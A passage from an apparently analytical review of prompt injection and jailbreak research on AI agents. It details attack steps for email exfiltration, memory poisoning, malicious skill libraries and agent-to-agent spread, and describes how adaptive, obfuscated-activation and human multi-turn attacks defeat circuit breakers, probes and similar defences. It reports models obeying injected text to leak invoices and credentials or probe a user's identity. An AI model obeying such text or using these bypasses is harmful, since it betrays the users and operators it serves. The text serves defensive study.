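4. The model continues the sequence. If it treats the stranger's line as an instruction, it writes a request to the mail tool, with the invoices attached and the outside address filled in.
5. The program sends the mail from the user's own account.
6. The mail tool confirms the delivery, and the model writes the summary. The user may notice nothing.

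The stranger needs no password and never talks to the model directly. The attack still fails if the user never asks about the mail, if the model ignores the line, or if the program makes the user approve outgoing messages. Most experiments start at step 3 or 4, so their success rates are higher than the chance that any one hostile email works.

Greshake and colleagues built and attacked a mock GPT-4 assistant that had tools for search, web pages, email, an address book and notes. They also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, by hiding instructions in a web page that the user had open. They showed that the attacks could work but did not measure how often they succeeded.

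Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a jailbreak, but it accepted one that arrived in retrieved text, a newer channel that Microsoft had not protected. The attackers also only had to state a goal. In one test, they hid a prompt instructing Bing Chat to learn the user's real name without raising suspicion. Bing Chat asked about the user's plans and job, learned that the user was a journalist, and then asked whether they wrote under a pen name. The prompt had suggested none of these questions, so the model's conversational skill helped the attackers once the injection had worked.

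Other injections were fragile. Greshake and colleagues influenced GitHub Copilot's code suggestions through comments in a software package, but the effect became much weaker when they put the same comments into a larger program.

### The same attack in two places

A tool gives the model at least two pieces of text: a description, which the model reads before choosing a tool, and an output, which it reads after using one. Different people may control the two. The company that publishes a calendar tool writes its description, but anyone who can send an invitation may write part of its output.

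*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same attack works equally well in a tool's output and in its description. The researchers ran 13 models on AgentDojo, a set of simulated applications in which an agent carries out ordinary tasks while an attacker tries to divert it. The four suites of tasks covered banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. The attacker controlled one tool. For each pairing of a user's task with an attacker's goal, the researchers added byte-identical text to either that tool's output or its description. They kept everything else the same and judged success by what the agent did.

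Over the whole experiment, attacks succeeded 37.5% of the time through outputs and 31.5% through descriptions, but the rates varied greatly between models. The next table shows six of the 13 models, with rates averaged over the four suites. The last column shows how much a model's worst-case rate rises above its output rate when a tester also tries descriptions and takes the higher rate in each suite.

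| Model | Attack in the output | Attack in the description | Rise in worst-case rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4% | 44.6% | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 27.2% | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 4.7% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% | 0 |

Gemini-3-Flash ranked above GPT-4.1 on tool outputs but below it on descriptions. Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order in this way. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half the pairs, so a model's rank on one channel was a poor predictor of its rank on the other.

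Testing the second channel raised the worst-case rate by 9.1 points on average, from 37.5% to 46.5% (rounded). The median rise was only 1.4 points. Without Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, the average rise was 2.1 points.

GPT-4o's rise equals the median, but it rests on a difference of only two attacks. The travel suite was the only one where attacks through descriptions succeeded more often than attacks through outputs, at 18 of 35 against 16 of 35. A gap that small could easily be chance. Taking the higher of two uncertain rates also pushes the result up even if both channels are equally dangerous, although chance cannot explain a rise of 66 points.

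A second channel therefore often gives little extra help to an attacker who already has one way in, but sometimes it helps a great deal. An average across models would overstate the danger for most of them and badly understate it for Gemini-3-Flash.

Developers can partly predict which channel will be weaker for a given model. Sakib and colleagues used results from three suites to predict this in a fourth, and were right in 76.9% of cases. The pattern did not carry over in the same way to models from a provider they had left out, so a developer who changes supplier would have to test again. Defences would also have to be tested on each channel, since two that reduced attacks through outputs did not reduce attacks through descriptions.

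The experiment covered only two channels and one main family of attack texts. The attacker's goal also mattered, and its effect varied between models even more than the channel's effect did. Some of the gap between the channels may exist because a model always sees a tool's description but sees the tool's output only if it uses the tool.

### Larger models and hostile tool responses

Tool outputs would matter less if larger models were better at ignoring the instructions in them. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on this in *More Vulnerable than You Think*. They took partly completed tasks, inserted an attack into the last tool response and recorded what the agent did next. The attacks were designed to steal the user's data (information leakage), change the task (instruction override) or alter the agent's answer (forced output). GPT-4o-mini judged whether each attack had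 succeeded.

| Models, smaller to larger | Information leakage | Instruction override | Forced output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 to 72 billion parameters | 93.7% to 77.8% | 40.5% to 16.0% | 28.3% to 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion | 98.8% to 89.7% | 37.0% to 31.5% | 9.7% to 16.2% |
| InternLM2.5, 7 to 20 billion | 85.2% to 82.3% | 51.2% to 26.7% | 7.2% to 9.5% |

In all three families, the larger model was better at resisting leakage and override but worse at resisting forced output. Xiong and colleagues suggest that an attempt to steal data or replace the task looks hostile, while an instruction about what to write in the answer looks like an ordinary request. Larger models are better at following ordinary requests. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it separately. With about 200 test cases, the rise for InternLM2.5 could also be due to chance.

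GPT-4o was more vulnerable than GPT-4o-mini to all three attacks. Instruction override, for example, worked on 26.0% of attempts against GPT-4o and 9.5% against GPT-4o-mini. All these models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

Users would have had trouble noticing the leaks, because GPT-4o completed nearly as many of its tasks with a leakage attack (73.1%) as without one (75.5%). The attack succeeded 86.0% of the time.

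### Memory lets one injection act again

An assistant that keeps notes can carry an injection from one conversation into the next. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this with an injected prompt that made their mock assistant save part of the attack in its notes. After they reset the assistant, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read its notes on the last conversation. It then started following the attack again.

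Most memory systems save something from each session, often in rewritten form. They later search for entries relevant to a new request and add them to the model's context. A planted instruction therefore works only if the system saves it, a later search retrieves it and the model follows it.

*AgentPoison* (2024) describes an attack on the search an agent runs over its memory or knowledge base. The attacker places poisoned entries in that store. The search usually relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. The attacker looks for a short trigger phrase that moves the embedding of any request containing it into a small, distinctive region where the poisoned entries are the closest match. The researchers tested the attack on three agents, and it required no training of the model. But the attacker needs a way to write to the store, and the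 trigger has to appear in the request.

MINJA, an attack published in 2025, assumes much less access. The attacker only sends queries, as any user can, and the agent writes the poisoned record itself. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, 98.2% of its attempts to get a record into memory succeeded, though this is only the first step towards harm. The attacker can reach other people only if the agent shares one memory among several users.

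*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracks planted instructions through all the steps. Its attacker is closest to the stranger with the email, since he controls one tool result in one session and has no further contact with the agent. In one example, an email misrepresents a user's preference so that the agent forwards invoices to the attacker. The agent may leak one invoice even without memory, but if it has memory, it may save the false preference and leak every later invoice too.

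The researchers joined AgentDojo tasks into sequences of 3 to 35 sessions, added hostile text to a tool result in the first session, and let the agent continue with ordinary work. They ran 93 such sequences with GPT-5.6-Luna on each of five open-source memory systems. The table shows what happened to the planted instruction. The last two columns give the share of all later tasks in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal, first with a basic text and then with one they had optimised for the memory system.

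| Memory system | Saved to memory | Retrieved in later tasks | Obeyed when retrieved | Later tasks attacked | Later tasks attacked, optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | 97.8% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

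The fifth column is the product of the two before it. For A-MEM, 89.8% × 23.4% gives 21.0%.

With the basic text, the agent followed the injected instruction in the first session in only 21% to 25% of sequences, but four of the five systems saved it to memory almost every time. An injection that failed at first could therefore still work later. With the optimised text, the attack worked more often in later tasks than in the first session on every system, so a test that ended with the first session would have missed most of the danger. On A-MEM, the rates were 44.0% in later tasks and 19.4% in the first session.

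The Letta results also show that when the attack worked on one later task, it tended to work on others in the same sequence. It succeeded in 15.3% of later tasks, but these successes fell in only 16.7% of the sequences. Each sequence had at least two later tasks, so independent successes at that rate would have affected at least 28% of sequences.

The design of the memory made a large difference. In one banking sequence, Graphiti stored the hostile text word for word, but its search returned only short facts that left the text out. This protection didn't depend on recognising the attack. Graphiti also had the lowest rate with three other models.

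Deleting the original entry would often have been too late, because when an agent acts on a planted instruction, the memory system may save a record that repeats the instruction. Among later sessions that retrieved hostile text, 18% to 40% retrieved at least one of these copies. With the optimised texts, the range was 37% to 63%.

Old, harmless memories weakened the attack. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 48 ordinary conversations and mixed tasks from different applications, the attack worked in 0% to 5.3% of later tasks. It still worked at least once in 45% of sequences on Memora.

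Two features of the study favour the attacker. First, the program passed complete tool results to the memory systems, which helps explain why they saved the hostile text so often. A product that remembered only what the user had said would save less of it. Second, to optimise the text, an attacker would need to know which memory system the victim used and have a copy to practise on. Memory attacks do also happen outside laboratories. Yang and colleagues cite a February 2026 Microsoft report on the manipulation of AI memory for profit.

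### Skills that agents write for themselves

Some coding agents save small programs, called skills, and consult them when writing new ones. They may also use skills from public libraries that anyone can contribute to. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can only publish skills in such a library and cannot see the victim's tasks or prompts. The attack works when the agent reads a published skill and copies its malicious part into a new one, even if the agent never runs the published skill.

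In one experiment, researchers put eight malicious skills beside 232 harmless ones. The malicious skills contained code that sent passwords and keys to the attacker. The lines around this code made it look like required reporting code and included a comment with an instruction to copy it exactly. The agents then worked on 153 real programming problems. For each problem, the agent received the five most relevant skills and wrote a new one.

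All six models wrote malicious skills, on 20.3% to 41.8% of the tasks. Nearly all of these skills ran and contacted the attacker's server. Removing the lines that encouraged copying cut DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate from 41.8% to 11.1%, so a malicious example alone was sometimes enough to make the model write a malicious skill.

The researchers removed the planted skills after the first round and let the agents continue for five more. In each round, they replaced half the library with skills the agents had just written.

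| Model | Parameters | Tasks with a new malicious skill, first test | After the planted skills were gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-Small-2 | 22 billion | 37.3% | Held steady |
| Gemma-4 | 31 billion | 23.5% | Rose to 29.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | about 80 billion | 36.6% | Rose to 68% |
| GPT-OSS | 120 billion | 20.3% | Fell slowly |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | about 230 billion | 20.3% | Fell to the baseline at once |
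| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 1.6 trillion | 41.8% | Fell to the baseline at once |

Neither column follows model size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the malicious code most often, but its skills were so specific to one task that later searches did not find them. Qwen3 wrote general-purpose skills, which are more reusable, but this also meant that searches kept returning them for unrelated tasks and the code continued to spread.

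When Wu, Shi and colleagues rewrote the skill descriptions to suit one type of testing task, Qwen3 reached 86.7% (13 of 15 tasks), the highest rate in the paper. A control with the malicious code removed scored 7 of 15 on the same measure, so the measure apparently counts some harmless resemblance as copying. The control scored far lower in the main test, so this problem affects those results less.

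The set-up also made copying likely, because the agent had to write a new skill for every task instead of running an old one. The researchers chose tasks that suited the planted skills. On all 500 tasks in the benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate was 25.8%. About 3% of the library was malicious, whereas an audit they cite found that 0.16% of skills in public marketplaces (157 of 98,380) were deliberately malicious. But an attacker does not need a large share of the library if the search puts one malicious skill among the five the agent reads. A fixed warning in the agent's instructions cut the rate to 6.7% or less.

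### Spread between agents

An agent that can both read and send messages can pass an injection on. In Greshake and colleagues' mock application, the assistant read an email containing an injection, looked up the user's contacts and sent them the same injection. Any assistant that read those emails could do the same. Wu, Shi and colleagues describe later attacks that spread through messages (Morris II), changes to configuration files that agents rewrite (AgentWorm) and memory (Zombie Agents).

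Agents that work together can also lose track of where an instruction came from. If one agent summarises an attachment for another, the second may treat a stranger's demand as a colleague's request. Darapaneni and colleagues propose labelling every message with the source of its instructions and keeping that label through each summary. Neither MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, nor A2A, which connects agents to each other, carries such a label, so developers have to add their own. The only illustration Darapaneni and colleagues give is the invented refund case, which does not measure how often a second agent is deceived.

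An email injection spreads widely if each victim creates more than one new victim on average. Suppose a hijacked assistant writes to 50 contacts, 40% of them use an assistant that can read and send mail, and 4% of those assistants follow the injected instructions. Each victim then creates 50 × 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.8 new ones, and the outbreak dies away. If 60% of the contacts use such an assistant, the number is 1.2 and the outbreak grows, although no assistant has become easier to hijack. If better resistance then cut the share that follow the instructions to 3%, the number would fall to 0.9 and the outbreak would die away again.

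These figures are invented, and Greshake and colleagues' demonstration provides no real ones. In the skill experiment, the malicious code died out with some models and multiplied with others, so both outcomes are possible.

### Whether channels multiply when combined

If an attacker tries one channel and then the other, and the attempts do not affect each other, the chance that at least one works cannot exceed the sum of the two success rates. For GPT-4.1, the measured rates are 54.9% through outputs and 6.8% through the other channel, so the limit is 61.7%. Darapaneni and colleagues' claim that attack surface grows with the product of an agent's additions therefore does not hold for separate attempts of this kind.

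Attacks that use two channels together could exceed this limit. A model that ignores an instruction in a tool's output might obey it if it has already read the same instruction in the tool's description. Sakib and colleagues never put the text in both places, so their experiment doesn't show whether this happens. Yang and colleagues suggest that several copies in memory can make an instruction look like an established rule. They found more copies with the optimised texts, which also worked more often, but those texts were also worded differently, so the extra copies may not explain the result.

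Multiplying the number of sources of outside text by the number of ways to act gives a count of routes to check. An assistant with four sources and three ways to act has 12 routes from a source to an action. This does not make a successful attack 12 times as likely as it would be with one route, because every route passes through the same model.

Memory multiplies the harm from one injection more directly. In the A-MEM tests with the basic text, a single injection led to an average of 0.25 harmful actions in the first session and about 1.6 in the sessions that followed, with no further input from the attacker.

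## Whether one defence inside the model can cover every channel

Hostile material from any channel passes through the same language model before the email assistant acts. A developer who could stop harmful processing inside the model might therefore protect every channel at once, including channels the company adds later. This is the strongest objection to premise 2, because existing defences would then already cover inputs from a new channel.

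Each layer of a language model computes activations, a list of numbers for every token, from those of the layer before. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that the activations behind a harmful answer do not depend on the attack that elicited the answer. If so, a defender needs examples of harmful answers but does not have to anticipate every prompt that could elicit one.

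### How circuit breakers work

The *circuit breakers* method retrains a model so that its activations change direction when it starts to produce a harmful answer. Training adjusts one copy of the model while the original stays fixed.

It also uses two sets of examples. The *circuit breaker set* contains harmful answers. A model that already refuses harmful requests would rarely produce the activations associated with such answers, so Zou and colleagues removed the requests and kept only the answers. The *retain set* contains ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous. For Llama 3, they added examples of proper refusals so that the model would keep its ability to refuse.

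Each training step has four parts:

1. Both copies read some examples from each set, and the program records their activations at chosen layers, such as layers 10 and 20 of Llama 3 8B.
2. For the harmful examples, the program measures how closely the new activations point in the same direction as the original ones. This is the *rerouting loss*.
3. For the ordinary examples, it measures the distance between the new activations and the original ones. This is the *retain loss*.
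4. It adjusts the second copy to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses.

In symbols:

Rerouting loss = max(0, cos(original, new))

Retain loss = ‖original − new‖

Total = α(1 − *t*/2*T*) × rerouting loss + α(*t*/2*T*) × retain loss

Here *t* is the current step, *T* is the total number of steps and α is a constant. The weight on rerouting falls from α to α/2 during training, while the weight on retaining rises from zero to α/2. The retain loss can start with no weight because the two copies are identical at first.

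Suppose the activations had only two numbers, and a harmful answer gave (3, 4) in the original model. If the new copy gives (4, 3), the cosine between the two is 24/25, or 0.96, so the rerouting loss is still high. If it gives (4, −3), the cosine and the loss are both zero. The later layers learned to continue a harmful answer from something like (3, 4), so when they receive (4, −3), the model usually produces nonsense or a refusal.

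### Results for text, images and agents

Zou and colleagues tested the method on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests the models fulfilled.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | With circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
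| Optimised string of tokens (GCG) | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The training examples included none of these attacks, so the result supports the idea that different attacks lead to similar activations. Scores on a test of conversational ability barely changed, but Llama 3 refused to answer in 6.2% of ordinary conversations, up from 2.2%.

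Protection still depended on which kinds of harm the training covered, rather than which kinds of attack. When the researchers trained on one category of harmful answer, such as cybercrime, the protection carried over best to similar categories.

Researchers tested circuit breakers on a version of LLaVA, attacking it with images optimised to make its answers start with agreement. Circuit breakers cut the share of harmful requests it fulfilled by 84%. To test agents, the researchers wrote 100 requests for harmful actions and forced the model to begin its reply with a tool call. Circuit breakers cut the share it fulfilled by more than 80%.

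These experiments do not fully test the objection to premise 2. The researchers trained the defence on harmful examples with images before testing it on images, and on harmful tool calls before testing it on agents. A defence trained only on text might not have worked in either case. The harmful requests to the agents also came directly from the user, so the experiments did not test prompt injection.

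### Latent adversarial training and probes

Other defences use activations in adversarial training. Ordinarily, developers attack a model with hostile text and train it to respond safely. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that attacks the model's activations instead.

Latent adversarial training first looks for a small change to the activations that would make the model give a harmful answer. It then adjusts the model's weights so that the model answers safely despite the change, and repeats the process with new examples. It tries to make the answer safe across a neighbourhood of activations, whereas circuit breakers move harmful activations somewhere else.

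On Llama 3 8B, the researchers combined this method with two other kinds of safety training. Attacks in which the attacker wrote the start of the answer succeeded 6.8% of the time, down from 48.8%. The success rate of attacks combining many-shot jailbreaking with GCG fell from 16.5% to zero. The model's score on a general knowledge test dropped slightly, from 63.8% to 61.3%.

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, without changing the model, and raises an alarm if they look harmful. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's activations contain, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains, and later adapted them to monitor models for misuse.

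Probes take very little compute. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. The model itself needs roughly 54 billion, at two operations per weight. On a fixed collection of jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, probes were about as robust as separate classifier models.

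Zou and colleagues compared probes with circuit breakers, using the same training examples and about the same rate of mistaken refusals. Across five tests on Llama 3, the average attack success rate was 32.6% without either defence, 9.0% with a simple probe, 6.8% with a more complex probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The comparison probably favours the probes, because the attacker did not know about them and did not try to avoid them.

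All three methods work only if harmful requests leave some common trace in the activations. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports patterns that separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts across several model families, which is evidence that such a trace exists. But a trace visible in existing jailbreaks may disappear when attackers try to hide it.

### When attackers adapt to the defence

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) tested whether attackers could find inputs that produce a harmful answer while keeping the model's activations within the range a monitor accepts. Such attacks got past several kinds of monitor, including probes and detectors of unusual activations.

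The researchers also let a defender train a monitor on examples of these disguised activations. They concluded that such activations were widespread, since the monitor should soon have learned to catch them all if only a few kinds existed.

This weakens the objection to premise 2. All inputs pass through the same layers, but they can produce different activations there. A model may have thousands of activations per token at each layer, so an attacker can look for a combination of activations that the defence doesn't cover, much as they would look for a prompt that it doesn't cover.

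JBShield is a detector that looks for signs of a toxic request and of a jailbreak in a model's activations. Its developers reported that no adaptive attack had succeeded against it. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) found that the ordinary GCG attack also failed to evade it, but that an attack designed to weaken the model's tendency to refuse and lower both of the detector's scores at once succeeded.

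*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) re-examined one of the original tests of circuit breakers. In this test, the attacker changes the numbers that the model converts tokens into, rather than the tokens themselves. Zou and colleagues had reported attack success rates of 15.7% for Mistral and 9.6% for Llama 3.

Schwinn and Geisler raised the attack success rates to 57.2% and 51.7% by changing the optimisation method and starting from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of x's. Both rates rose to 100% when they then generated 20 answers per request during the attack and counted a success if any of them was harmful.

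The same attack also worked every time on three models without circuit breakers, so its success does not show that circuit breakers are useless. The attack requires the model's weights, and Schwinn and Geisler call it unrealistically strong for closed models. It matters more for open models that accept images, because image inputs give an attacker similar but less complete control.

People without access to the weights also broke the defence. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced testers to attack protected versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat interface. Up to three testers worked on each of 240 harmful requests, with at most 30 minutes each. For comparison, the researchers counted how many requests succeeded with at least one of six automated attacks.

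| Defence | Automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| Cygnet (circuit breakers plus other controls) | 0%, as reported by its developers | 70.4% |
| DeRTa (trains the model's answers, not its activations) | 68.3% | 87.9% |

The automated figure for Cygnet comes from the circuit breaker paper, so it may not be directly comparable. In the other rows, the humans could hold a conversation, while each automated attack had one message. More than 90% of the successful human attacks needed several messages, so part of the gap may come from the conversation rather than human skill.

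Some testers beat circuit breakers by changing the vocabulary. One described a virus without using the word, told the model to call such things "bands" and continued with the new vocabulary. This resembles the codes that attackers can teach a model within a prompt, and it suggests that the defence reacted partly to particular words. Testers also complained that the protected model produced gibberish on harmless subjects. One said that a question about what doctors do could trigger this as soon as the answer mentioned disease.

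### The Attacker Moves Second

In the broadest re-test, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 defences. They argue that most developers had tested their defences against old attacks, or against general-purpose attacks with little computing power. For the re-test, they built attacks that adapt to each defence. A program writes candidate prompts, scores the results and uses the best prompts to write new ones. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

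Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the defences:

- Against circuit breakers, an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests tested.
- MetaSecAlign, which trains models to resist prompt injection, went from 2% to 96% on AgentDojo.
- *Spotlighting*, which marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text, and *prompt sandwiching*, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, had rates as low as 1% against fixed attacks. Both rose above 95%.
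- Four separate detectors did little better. The adaptive attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth.

The researchers used different tests for different defences, so these rates cannot be used to rank them. They also gave the attacker a large amount of computing power and did not try to measure how much work each defence added. A defence that made an attack require a thousand times more computation would still fail this test if the attacker had enough computing power. The results therefore refute the claim that these defences stop a determined attacker, but they are weaker evidence about per-input robustness, which premise 3 concerns.

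In the study by Li and colleagues, a successful jailbreak of the model with circuit breakers took human attackers 13.9 minutes on average. That might deter someone who is merely curious, but not someone with a serious use for the answer.

Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with defences that train a model against existing attacks, and suggest that such training does not carry over to new ones. This explanation does not fit circuit breakers very well, since Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers to avoid having to collect attacks. The disguised activations found in the 2024 study are a more likely reason why circuit breakers fail against new attacks.

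### Harmful content and unauthorised instructions

Even a perfect detector of harmful content would leave much of the email assistant's problem unsolved. The right response to some requests depends on who makes them:

| Request | Typed by the user | Hidden in a stranger's email |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how to build a weapon | Refuse | Refuse |
| Send the latest invoices to this address | Do it | Ignore it |

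A jailbreak usually aims for an answer in the first row, which is harmful whoever asks for it and so may leave the same trace in the activations each time. A prompt injection often aims for an action in the second row, which is wrong only because the user did not ask for it. If the circuit breaker set included examples of sending invoices, the assistant would become worse at sending them for its user.

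Zou and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method, circuit breakers, targets content that a model should *never* produce. They give the example of an attacker who makes a model mislabel a picture, which circuit breakers would not prevent because no label is harmful in itself.

Realistic injections often look like ordinary work. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which attackers had to make an agent do something related to its current task. In one case, an agent was sorting a user's mail, and the attacker wanted it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. Attackers succeeded against all 13 models, in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts depending on the model.

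Nasr and colleagues found the same difficulty with detectors. One of their successful injections presented deleting a file as a routine part of rescheduling a meeting. A detector that blocked such sentences would also block many real office emails.

A defence against these attacks must therefore keep track of where each instruction came from. The program that runs the assistant has this information because it fetched the email, but the model has to infer it from text that the attacker may have written. When Nasr and colleagues attacked defences that train models to separate instructions from data, most of their attempts imitated messages from the system's operator. A defence that reads the source of an instruction from the model's activations could fail in the same way if the model has mistaken the source.

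*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) leaves the decision about authority to a check outside the model, because it argues that developers can lower the failure rate of a defence inside the model but can never guarantee that it will work. The inner defence stopped 94% of a fixed set of attacks. None of 12 adaptive attempts to authorise an action got past the outer check. Twelve attempts are weak evidence alone, but the paper also offers a proof that hostile text cannot change the outer check's decision.

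Injections and jailbreaks overlap. An injection can ask for something harmful in itself, such as malicious code, and a defence against harmful content might stop it. A jailbreak can avoid obviously harmful content, as Fu and colleagues did by splitting requests into innocent fragments.

### One method tested on both kinds of attack

A 2026 defence makes it possible to compare the two problems more directly. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained models to have the same activations for two versions of a prompt, one clean and one altered by an attacker. The clean version goes to a fixed copy of the original model, and training pulls the new model's activations for the altered version towards the result:

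Loss = Σ ‖new(altered) − original(clean)‖²

The sum covers every layer, but only the tokens at the end that both prompts share. These tokens, usually about six, mark the end of the user's message and the start of the answer.

For jailbreaks, the clean prompt is a plain harmful request, and the altered one disguises that request. The model learns to treat the disguised request like the plain one, which it already refuses. For injections, the clean prompt contains a task and harmless data, and the altered one adds an instruction to the data. The model learns to continue as if the instruction were not there. No one has to label the instruction as harmful, so the method suits the second row of the table better than circuit breakers do.

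The researchers tested five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against each defended model. Both kinds of attack succeeded nearly every time without a defence, and the defence reduced successful jailbreaks to almost zero on three of the five models.

The results for injections were weaker. On GPT-OSS-20B, the attacker still succeeded 37.0% of the time against activation training, compared with 57.4% against a similar method that trains the model's output instead of its activations. The output method had done better against fixed attacks, however. On Gemma-4-E4B, neither method made the model robust to adaptive injections, even though activation training had made it robust to adaptive jailbreaks.

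One would expect this if unauthorised instructions are harder to recognise than harmful content. The comparison isn't exact, because the two experiments used different training examples and attack goals. A lack of examples is an unlikely explanation, however, since the researchers used about 500 pairs for injections and only 100 for jailbreaks. In the main adaptive test of injections, the attacker also had a trivial goal, which was to make the model begin its answer with the word "Hacked". None of the injection tests involved an agent with tools, so the results may not apply to an assistant that can send mail.

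### The same defence on two channels

To test the objection to premise 2 directly, researchers would send the same hostile text through several channels to a model with an internal defence. Sakib and colleagues repeated their comparison between tool outputs and tool descriptions, this time using simpler defences that act outside the model. They ran it on three models and only the banking tasks.

| Defence | Attack in the output | Attack in the description | Ordinary tasks completed |
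|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeat the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Mark untrusted text (spotlighting) | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Filter the tools, including their descriptions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

With either prompt-level defence, repeating the request or spotlighting, attacks through descriptions succeeded at least three times as often as attacks through outputs. Most of that gap existed without any defence. Repeating the request cut successful attacks through outputs by about two-fifths but did nothing to stop attacks through descriptions. Spotlighting made almost no difference to attacks through outputs, so repeating the request is the experiment's only clear case of a defence that worked on one channel and not the other.

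A plausible explanation for that case is that repeating the request reminds the model of its task after it has read a hostile output, but a hostile tool description may look like part of the task's instructions.

The filter stopped every attack on both channels by withholding tools from the model. This removed some of the assistant's capabilities, and the share of ordinary tasks the models completed fell by more than half.

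## Whether more capable models resist each attack better

In experiments with models of different sizes, robustness did not automatically improve with capability. If it did, Premise 3 would fail, because the email assistant would get harder to hijack with each new model, even as it gained new inputs. Training against attacks does help, and larger models learn more from each example, but attackers can often keep up.

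### Size without safety training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). For six of the seven tasks, they turned the models into classifiers that sort texts into two groups, such as spam and ordinary email. An attack succeeded if adding a few tokens changed a model's answer from correct to wrong. The researchers excluded texts that a model misclassified without any attack, so that a small model's ordinary errors would not be mistaken for vulnerability to attack.

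The researchers used three attacks. The simplest added ten random tokens and tried new ones until the answer changed or the budget ran out. GCG, the gradient-based text attack, improved ten tokens step by step. BEAST, which did not need the model's weights, built a string of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the most promising versions.

Larger models were often, but not always, more robust. GCG succeeded against the smallest Pythia model on almost every film review and against the largest on fewer than 20%. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size seemed to help on film reviews but not on spam. Xiong and colleagues had found similarly mixed results for agents, with larger models resisting two kinds of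 hostile tool response better and a third kind worse.

The seventh task was closer to an ordinary jailbreak. The researchers put harmful questions to the chat versions of Qwen2.5, and this time robustness rose steadily with size. These versions had already been through safety training, and Howe and colleagues think the larger ones learned more from it.

### Training against attacks

To test that explanation, Howe and colleagues trained the classifiers on attacked texts. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size.

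Larger models needed fewer training rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took more computation, so they needed more in total. A large model that started with an advantage kept it as training went on but did not increase it.

Before extra training, an attacker who used a millionth of a Pythia model's original training compute on each text could fool the model half the time on the spam task. After extra training that used only 0.001% of the original compute, the same attacker succeeded less than 10% of the time.

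The protection depended on where the attacker put the hostile tokens. In training, they always came at the end of the text. When they came 90% of the way through instead, the larger models kept most of their protection, while the smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the start, no model resisted them reliably.

That result matters for premise 3 because new channels put hostile text in new places. If the email assistant's developer had trained it only on hostile text in signatures at the end of a message, a larger model might also resist hostile text in the last paragraph, but the experiment gives no reason to expect it to resist hostile text in the subject line.

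### The slope-of-one test

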